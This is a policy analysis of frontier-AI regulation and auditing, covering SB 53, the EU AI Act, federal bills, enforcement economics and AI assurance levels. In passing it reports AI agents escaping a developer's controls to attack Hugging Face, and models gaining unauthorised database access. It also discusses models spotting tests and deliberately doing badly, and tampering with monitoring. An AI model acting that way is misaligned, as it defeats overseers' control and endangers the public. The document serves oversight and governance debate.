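The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026, and the AI Office had indicated that it would treat signatories still implementing the Code during the first year as acting in good faith. The Commission therefore had less than five months of 2026 in which it could fine providers, which is too short to show how strict it will be. It can also demand documents, evaluate models itself and order providers to restrict or withdraw them.

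| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | More than 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million revenue | More than 10^26 operations; main duties above $500 million revenue | Presumed above 10^25 operations; no revenue threshold |
| Main duties | Disclose; follow own framework | Disclose; follow own framework | Disclose; test models; assess and mitigate risks |
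| Incident reports | Within 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

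For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum European penalty is $600 million, which is 600 times the most California can seek for a single violation of SB 53.

### SB 53's first year

SB 53's first year produced more evidence of danger than of compliance. Ziosi notes that risks which were hypothetical when the law passed have since been documented, as models exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. California still had to decide how detailed frameworks should be, which companies the rules should cover and how to sort through incident information. The report calls SB 53 a critical first step and recommends that the state expand its evaluation capacity, ensure it gets enough information on serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research. Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake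 in the outcome, including a writer who joined Anthropic and an adviser who joined OpenAI.

A company that writes its own safety framework can also argue about what the framework meant, as OpenAI did in an early dispute over SB 53. In February 2026 The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI denied this, arguing that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods.

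The break-in at Hugging Face exposed a different weakness. Under SB 53, a company could plausibly argue that a serious warning sign of this kind isn't a critical safety incident. The definition covers loss of control of a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, but the thresholds for that are 50 people and $1 billion, and the attack is not known to have come close to either. OpenAI would then have had to report the attack only if its models had used deception to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

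According to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August, served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, and was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. He sued on 16 November. The caption of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53 and apply to businesses generally. SB 53 leaves duties and remedies under other laws in place, so its $1 million cap does not limit what the state can seek under those laws.

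The complaint alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models while training and experimenting with them, assured the public that it strictly controlled these tests, and missed signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. He wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the alleged conduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI company had identified, and pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards it had produced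 since the attack.

Although the allegations remain unproven, the suit shows other developers that California is willing to sue a leading company over what happens inside its laboratories. They can learn less from it about how the state will treat a company that quietly departs from its framework without causing an incident.

### Federal proposals

None of the three main federal proposals had become law by the start of December 2026. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse and must be reintroduced to be considered again. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, found that their AI policy was still unclear.

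#### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) with four others on 23 July 2026. The House referred it to its energy and commerce committee and its science committee the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The bill borrows heavily from SB 53 but requires more of developers as they grow.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require all frontier developers to publish transparency reports and to report critical incidents to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours. Loss of control of a model would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt, so the Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified.

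Large developers would also have to follow a published framework and have an outside party audit their compliance with it every year. They could pay the auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other, and payment could not depend on the result. A developer would count as large if, over the previous 36 months, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This would cover a well-funded start-up that spends heavily before it earns much, which SB 53's main duties might not cover.

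A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks within 180 days of the law's enactment and review them every year. Developers would still write their own frameworks, but would have to meet those requirements.

Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Under Secretary, to assess whether their precautions are adequate. The organisation would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it was responding to any recommended corrections, and the organisation would have another seven to give an opinion on whether the response was adequate. The developer would then publish a summary and a redacted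 copy of the assessment, both of which rivals could read.

These assessments would apply a kind of performance standard, under which a developer's precautions are adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of both. This would let a model with very large expected benefits carry a very large risk, and two competent assessors could easily disagree about the benefits or the risk. The section on verification penalises very large developers for failing to hire the assessor, give it access or respond to it, but sets no penalty for not meeting the standard itself. The Under Secretary could still make rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

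The Secretary of Commerce could immediately suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An assessor that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary could also act without a referral. For other breaches, the maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation, as in California, but each day would count as a separate violation, so a 90-day breach could cost $90 million. The federal Attorney General and any state attorney general who opted in could sue.

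How far federal law should override state law remains contested. A discussion draft that preceded the bill in June included a three-year limit on state regulation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that in November Trahan was reworking the bill to override only less stringent state laws. Her version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and she was considering going ahead without him.

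#### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has been promoting a narrower bill of its own in Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes it, drawing on a Politico report from October 2026. Under the bill, developers would test their models, disclose the findings and submit to periodic evaluation by outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. As in the FRONTIER Act, developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the outcome.

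Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would need a federal judge's approval. It would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls would cause more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Requiring a judge's approval protects developers from arbitrary orders but could delay action in an emergency. Anthropic has reason to care about that protection, because the Trump administration forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

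The draft would also override some state laws, including California's. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable". He said it was more than other frontier developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

#### The American AI Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, went furthest with the American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before releasing or substantially modifying them, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. MeriTalk reports that the agency would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or assist with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The House referred the bill to its energy and commerce committee and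 its intelligence committee.

An executive order that Trump signed in June provides for similar access for up to 30 days, but makes it voluntary for developers. The order also rules out mandatory licensing. Gottheimer argues that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

Under his bill, the NSA would have 30 days to evaluate a model and could extend this by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so understaffing at the agency could reduce the approval requirement to a delay of at most 60 days. The review would also come too late to prevent an accident like the one at Hugging Face, which involved experimental models still undergoing internal tests.

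## Does a common legal minimum stop the race?

State laws and federal bills put competing developers under the same duties, so a careful company doesn't have to depend on a rival's promise. The argument that this stops a race to the bottom rests on five premises:

1. Developers behave unsafely because they compete, not because they don't know what is safe.
2. The rule reaches every rival whose speed matters.
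3. Someone can detect breaches.
4. A breach costs a company more than it gains.
5. The rule asks for the right things and keeps up with the technology.

Each premise can hold in part, and a law that meets them imperfectly may still slow the race.

### Law or voluntary agreement?

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI published different proposals for addressing the same problem within hours of each other on 30 November 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and outlines a federal law. Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin to train a frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block any that posed an unacceptable risk. Outside evaluators would work within every frontier developer. Developers would have to wait before using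 a much more capable model to improve its successors, and the law would limit how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei argues against relying on self-regulation alone, because a single company's defection could endanger the public even if all the others were careful. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises him as claiming that only a legal mandate can ensure that every company complies.

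OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a public post by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, calls for safety standards that all developers share. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and that pausing training of its most capable models in September had a "real competitive cost". This is the position of a careful player in an assurance game who can't see the others' choices. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the post gives governments no specific role and does not specify who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the standards. Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot.

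David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers and is his former AI czar, thinks the companies need neither a law nor an agreement. In a post of 13 September, reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down. He argues that their companies have a duopoly at the frontier, and that customers and product liability already give them reason to be cautious.

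The Trump administration also prefers voluntary measures, chiefly the White House accord. CNA reports that the signatories met on 3 December and agreed to aim for an independent committee of each company's board to review compliance by the end of January. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

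Trump could veto a binding law. Democrats will hold at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues, so they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override him if everyone voted. Some of Amodei's critics want to go much further than he does. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

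### Competition or ignorance?

Sacks's advice challenges the first premise, that competition prevents caution, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed down alone. After OpenAI's pause in September, Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and protect its weights (the numbers it learns in training) from theft. Dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were due to follow.

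Companies will evidently accept some delay for the sake of caution, but perhaps not enough. Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model in research on future models, while its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The gap roughly indicates how much more caution he thinks is right than his company will practise alone.

Competition can also improve safety. Amodei says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then became much more interested in the practices. He has an obvious interest in this account. Zvi Mowshowitz suggests in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates may name a practice partly to show that they fit in at Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false impression of how much recruits care about it.

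A more serious difficulty is that developers may not know how to be safe. Karnofsky (2024) warned in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that AI risk management was in its infancy and that premature rules could be ill-conceived and obstruct progress. If nobody knows how to contain a certain kind of model, a law requiring every company to follow the best current practice will leave them all unsafe.

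But competition is part of the reason for that ignorance, because a company that fears falling behind has less time to research safeguards. A rule that delays every developer can therefore help even when legislators don't know which precaution is needed, provided the companies use the delay to look for it. This supports waiting periods more than detailed technical instructions. A wait achieves little, however, if the missing knowledge would take decades to acquire, which Karnofsky thought quite possible.

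### Rivals under other governments

A federal law would bind every major American developer, including any that refused to slow down voluntarily. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives this as a reason to prefer regulation. The law would not bind companies in China, which Sacks predicts would "race ahead" if American companies paused (Asianet Newsable, *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*).

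How much this matters depends on the size of the American lead. Amodei estimates that it is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article hostile to his proposal. If a 90-day wait delayed the next American model by 90 days, it would use up a quarter to half of that lead. The real delay should be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models. But the wait would apply again to each big advance, so the losses could add up unless Chinese developers slowed down too.

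Amodei proposes slowing Chinese developers by other means. He wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely, and protect American models from theft and distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). If this works, the safety rule doesn't have to apply in China, because American developers have time to be careful while they remain ahead.

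The controls have been looser than that. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had been delivered by then, and Nvidia later said it had stopped shipping the H200, one of its advanced chips, to China. The department did not issue an interim rule against renting restricted chips through overseas data centres until 16 November. Members of both parties were trying to add stricter controls to the annual defence bill.

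An international pact would deal with the problem more directly. The United States has set up an incident-reporting hotline with China and encouraged further cooperation, and Amodei applauds both steps. The hotline helps the governments warn each other of accidents, but it does not require companies to be careful. Amodei and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* want more international coordination, while Sacks considers China very unlikely to join a global agreement.

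Export controls may also make a pact harder to reach. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development through technological barriers. A government that sees safety rules as part of a plan to contain it has little reason to adopt them.

#### Open-weight models and small developers

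Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no authority can recall every copy. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights 11 days later. Some American officials then called for restrictions on access to Chinese models, according to News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026). A law could bar American companies from offering such a model, but people elsewhere could still use and modify it.

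Restrictions on open-weight models would also meet opposition at home. OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia were among 32 companies and organisations that signed a letter asking policymakers not to restrict these models, and Google signed later. Anthropic was the only major frontier developer that neither signed nor publicly supported the letter.

Open weights weaken the second premise only if the models are close enough to the frontier to take customers from the leaders or speed up a competitor's research. A model that is well behind may still help criminals, but it gives a leading company little reason to cut its own tests.

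The same is true of developers below the legal thresholds. The rules Anthropic proposed in June 2026 would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic expects the computing power needed for a dangerous model to fall, so it wants to review the criteria at least once a year and eventually base them on models' capabilities.

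Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out a further problem with rules based on the size of a model's training run. A system's capabilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. They propose regulating large developers as businesses, much as American law regulates banks and insurers. That would cover a big company's next product whatever its design, but it could miss a small company that finds a cheaper way to build a dangerous system.

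### Detecting a breach

An inspector enforcing a waiting period would need to know when training ended and which models the company's researchers were using, but outsiders rarely see how a company trains a model or uses it internally. CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* reports that the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools to pace AI research because the world still lacks them.

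Written reports can help, but Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that is hard to game. He points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's SB 53 alongside its own Responsible Scaling Policy, and takes this as evidence that a company will write one document for the law and another that it uses. A company can have good reasons to keep the two separate, such as avoiding fines for missing an ambitious internal goal. But rivals that read only the legal document may learn little about how the company behaves.

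OpenAI's proposed measurement has a similar weakness. The company wants to base limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and has promised to publish its own figures. Diario TI reports that outsiders cannot verify these figures because they come from OpenAI's internal code. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has also admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between developers and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

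These problems are a reason to put evaluators inside the companies, as Amodei proposes. An evaluator with access to computer logs could check when researchers first used a new model, which is much easier than judging whether the company had taken reasonable care.

### What a breach costs

The expected penalty must exceed what a company gains by racing, and several of the maximum fines look too small. For a company whose revenue is running at $47 billion a year, they compare as follows:

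| Maximum fine | Amount | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | 11 minutes |
| New York, a later violation | $3 million | 34 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act, a violation lasting 90 days | $90 million | 17 hours |
| EU AI Act, 3% of annual turnover | $1.4 billion | 11 days |

If the company skips six weeks of required safety work and its early release raises revenue by 10% during those weeks, it gains about $540 million. The European fine outweighs this gain if the regulator catches and fully punishes more than 38% of offenders. California's fine for a single violation would be too small even if the state caught every offender. If the early release raised revenue by more than 26%, the European fine would also be too small, even if the regulator caught every offender.

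This calculation uses revenue, and the gain in profit would be smaller. It also leaves out any lasting advantage from being first, which could be worth far more than six weeks' extra sales.

Rapid growth weakens the European fine further, because the EU calculates it from turnover in the previous financial year. If the same company had turned over only $10 billion that year, the maximum would be $300 million. A percentage still keeps up with a company's growth better than a fixed sum does.

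Besides paying fines, a company can lose time. An order to hold back a model for six weeks cancels a six-week head start, however rich the company is. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026) reports that in June a Commerce Department order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's models, and that the company, which could not check its users' citizenship, cut everyone off after what it says was about 90 minutes' warning. The shutdown probably cost the company far more than any fine under SB 53 would have.

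Amodei wants orders that block a model to follow a defined administrative process, but they also have to come early. If a developer has already used the model to improve its successor, suspending the model may not remove the developer's advantage.

Liability for accidents can also make a breach expensive. Sacks thinks the leading companies already face massive liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. Amodei wants to keep that liability even for companies that comply with the new rules, but he does not think it is enough on its own. Liability mainly deters conduct that companies expect to cause provable harm.

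### Outdated rules and regulatory capture

Even a well-enforced rule may require the wrong precautions. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Legislators who set detailed requirements at the start of that period would have written them for much less capable models than those in use by the end.

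Karnofsky recommends starting with rough safety practices and revising them as companies and researchers learn more. Policymakers would encourage this process rather than either write detailed rules now or wait. A law can allow for this by setting general duties and letting an agency update the details. But the agency will then depend on experts, many of whom work for the companies it regulates.

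A common legal minimum creates a risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains influence over its regulator and uses that influence for its own benefit. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of a capture strategy based on "fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. In August 2026, he compared Amodei's plan for pre-release testing to the queue at a driving licence office, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only established companies could afford to comply. The worry also exists outside the political right. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, favours regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

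Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied in 2025 that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit the whole industry, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Thresholds answer part of the regulatory capture charge, since Anthropic's proposal would exempt a start-up with little revenue and modest spending. But a challenger about to cross the threshold must pay for compliance just as it begins to compete with companies that already have legal departments and approved models on the market.

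The industry does not uniformly want strict rules. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes regulations that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", according to Business Standard's *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, and its two founders gave another $50 million. OpenAI says the Brockmans' gift was personal. These donations are some evidence against the view that leading companies simply want regulation to shut out competition, though investors in many start-ups may also oppose rules that would help the leaders.

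A law that makes the race safer could also benefit Anthropic. That benefit alone is not evidence of regulatory capture, because a law meant to stop a race is supposed to give careful companies an advantage over careless ones. A requirement would be more suspicious if it cost newcomers a lot and did little to reduce risk. Regulators could check for this by asking what each requirement prevents and how much compliance would cost the next company that crosses the threshold.

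### The Basel accord of 1988

Banking regulators faced a similar problem in the 1980s. A bank's capital, which is mainly its owners' money, absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. More capital makes a bank safer but more expensive to run, and American banks complained that Japanese rivals with less capital were undercutting them. In July 1988, supervisors from 12 countries meeting in Basel agreed that international banks should hold capital equal to at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992.

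The accord had no legal force, so each country had to write it into national rules. The United States and Britain had agreed on a joint standard in 1987, which put pressure on countries whose banks needed access to New York and London. A Basel Committee working group later found that average capital at major banks in participating countries rose from 9.3% of risk-weighted assets in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996, although the accord may not have caused all of the increase. Banks never competed on entirely equal terms. Japan, for example, let its banks count part of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings as capital.

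Banks also found ways to comply without becoming safer. A $100 million loan to a company required $8 million of capital, whether the company was very secure or close to failure. Banks could therefore package their safest loans and sell them to investors, then keep riskier loans that earned more for the same capital. An unused $100 million credit line to a company required $4 million of capital if it ran for more than a year and none otherwise, so banks offered 364-day lines. Supervisors did not publish a full replacement for the accord until 2004.

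The case gives some support to the second premise. A common minimum can apply across borders if governments control something that foreign companies need. Access to American and European customers could give governments similar influence over Chinese AI developers, though less over those that publish their models' weights for anyone to download.

Basel gives stronger reason to doubt the fifth premise, because banks could follow the rule while defeating its purpose. An AI law that applied only to released models would encourage companies to keep risky models for internal use. That is one reason to cover internal training and use, as Amodei proposes. Developers could also get around his waiting period, which would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities", by improving their models in steps just small enough not to qualify.

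## What an audit can tell a rival

A legal minimum reassures a developer only if somebody checks that its rivals comply. How much the developer learns from an outside audit of a rival depends on what the auditor saw and how easily a careless company could have obtained the same result.

### How an audit differs from other checks

An evaluation can show how often a model writes working code that exploits a security flaw, but not whether the developer kept its promises. In a red-team exercise, testers attack a system to find failures that nobody anticipated, often by combining several small weaknesses. If they find nothing, the system may be robust, or the testers may have lacked time or skill.

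An auditor can use both as evidence, but also compares the company's conduct with stated criteria and reports whether it meets them. A government inspector may do the same work with legal powers, such as the European Commission's power to demand documents. A private auditor relies on a contract, or on a law that requires the company to cooperate, and can usually do no more than report.

### From criteria to follow-up

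Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework that staff will test every new model for dangerous hacking abilities before any researcher uses it. A rival wants to know whether the developer keeps that promise.

The auditor needs criteria that a company can fail. "Test before internal use" is one, but "take appropriate care" is too vague. The audit's scope sets which models, teams and dates it covers. An audit limited to released models would miss experimental ones, such as the research prototype behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

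Next, the auditor asks for access to the models, the test results, records of computing use and the staff involved. In this example, much of the evidence would come from comparing when each test ended with when researchers first used the model. The auditor can then rerun some of the tests and ask engineers whether a manager ever waived one. If the company withholds records without a good reason, the auditor should count that against it, as the standards for financial audits allow.

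An auditor's conclusion should state the period covered, any exceptions and how confident the auditor is. The company may correct factual mistakes but should not influence the conclusion. Its board, and sometimes a regulator, can read the full report, while outsiders usually get a summary or a redacted copy. The company then fixes any problems, and the auditor checks the fixes.

### Four levels of assurance

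*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for auditing the leading developers. It defines a frontier AI audit as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep, secure access to non-public information. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of or tampering with models and data, and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence.

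The main worry is that an auditor can be right about a model but wrong about the company, which has been called an abstraction error. A company runs many models, and the auditor may have examined only the safest one. The company may relax a filter or add a tool after the audit. Components that are safe on their own may be unsafe together. Thieves could also copy a model's weights from a poorly protected server and run them without the public product's safeguards. Audits should therefore cover the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

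The paper grades audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL), according to how much an outsider can safely conclude from them.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | What a clean report supports | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | One system shows no obvious dangerous abilities or glaring gaps in its safeguards | Practice may differ from the documents; the company may be hiding something |
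| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the model's internals; sample logs; safety documents; interviews across the company | The company ran the tests it reported and followed its procedures in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample; secret models; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, training data and decisions | The company has no major undisclosed training runs, and most concealment would have come to light | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
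| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | The company keeps to agreed limits even if it has strong reasons to cheat | Methods of evasion that the system's designers did not know about |

The cost estimates are very uncertain, but money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. A company with revenue of $47 billion a year takes in $5 million in less than an hour. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

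Customers mostly need protection from a developer's mistakes, and AAL-2 can catch many of those. A rival also has to consider deliberate cheating, because racing can give a company a reason to hide what it is doing. AAL-2 auditors assume the company is not actively deceiving them, so their report is most useful to rivals that already think the company is honest.

The levels are a proposal, and several contributors work for organisations that could gain from it, including the AI evaluators METR and Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions. But their account of current practice is unflattering to evaluators. In December 2025, audits of the kind they propose did not yet exist. Most outside evaluators had only an ordinary user's access. They tested models at a single point in time and rarely examined how the company made decisions. Developers often hired evaluators under confidential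 contracts, and some published reports did not name them.

There were a few exceptions. METR reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by the company's models, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first AAL-1 audits. OpenAI and Anthropic had also assessed each other's models. A competitor has the expertise and motive to find faults, but a company is unlikely to show a competitor its training records.

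### Why a model's outputs are not enough

An auditor with black-box access can only send prompts and read the answers, and so may miss that a model has recognised the test and is behaving differently or deliberately doing badly. The auditor is more likely to notice this with access to the model's written reasoning and internal activity, or with permission to retrain it. Filters around the model can also hide abilities that would reappear if the filters failed, so the auditor needs to test a version without them. The answers alone also do not prove that the tested model is the one in use. At AAL-2, auditors would check this by comparing statistical signatures of the two.

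A model's outputs reveal even less about the company. They do not show whether somebody skipped a test, or whether employees are using a more dangerous, unreleased model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to become an embedded evaluator. But METR found that about 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so tests of OpenAI's public products would not have examined it.

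### How far a pass should change a rival's mind

In the assurance game, a developer is careful if it thinks the probability that its rival will be careful is above one half. Suppose it puts that probability at 0.4, so it intends to race. An auditor then examines the rival.

A strict auditor passes 90% of careful companies and 30% of careless ones. Of 100 companies like the rival, 40 would be careful and 60 careless. The auditor would pass 36 of the careful companies and 18 of the careless ones, so a company that passes is careful with probability 36/54, or 0.67. Because this is above one half, the developer chooses care.

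A lax auditor also passes 90% of careful companies, but 80% of careless ones. It would pass 36 careful companies and 48 careless ones, so the probability that a company that passed is careful is 36/84, or 0.43. The developer still races, even though its rival has passed an audit.

| | Strict auditor | Lax auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Careful companies that pass | 90% | 90% |
| Careless companies that pass | 30% | 80% |
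| Belief after a pass | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Belief after a failure | 0.09 | 0.25 |

More generally, if *p* is the initial belief, *c* the pass rate of careful companies and *k* the pass rate of careless ones, the belief after a pass is *pc*/(*pc* + (1 − *p*)*k*). This exceeds one half only if *k* is below *pc*/(1 − *p*). A developer that starts at 0.4 needs an auditor that passes fewer than 60% of careless companies. For one that starts at 0.2, the limit is 22.5%, so even the strict auditor would not persuade it.

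Audits do not increase trust on average. The strict auditor raises the belief to 0.67 in 54% of cases and lowers it to 0.09 in the other 46%, which averages out at 0.4. Audits are useful because they let careful companies distinguish themselves from careless ones. More audits can help, but four independent lax auditors would all have to pass the rival to raise the belief to 0.52, just above one half. If they all relied on the same documents from the company, they would probably make the same mistakes, and the extra audits would add little.

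The pass rates also depend on whether a careless company hides evidence. An AAL-2 auditor might pass 30% of companies that are merely sloppy but 80% of those that hide evidence. Two rivals could therefore reasonably disagree about the value of the same report if one suspects the audited company of sloppiness and the other suspects it of fraud.

Competing developers each need evidence about the other. If an auditor examines only one of them, that company learns nothing about its competitor and may race for that reason. This is an argument for making audits compulsory for every frontier developer.

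### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois became the first US state to require audits of large frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts on 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The duty applies to developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A company that crosses the threshold later has 90 days before the duty begins, according to *Illinois advances AI safety bill with new oversight requirements*.

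The developer must have an independent third party audit its compliance with the Act every year. The audit includes whether the developer follows a published framework, which, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, covers how it assesses and mitigates catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, internal governance, outside evaluations and the internal use of models. The Act also sets rules for the auditor's access and for how the results are reported, retained and published. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

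A compliance audit can establish whether a developer kept the promises in its framework, but not whether those promises were adequate. A rival can partly judge their adequacy itself by reading the published framework, but it needs the audit to learn whether the developer keeps them.

The full findings may contain details that would help hackers or competitors, so rivals will probably have to rely on a summary or a redacted copy. Either can be enough if it shows which models and dates the auditor examined, which promises the company broke, and what the auditor could not see. A rival needs to know that a weakness existed and whether the company fixed it, but not how to exploit it.

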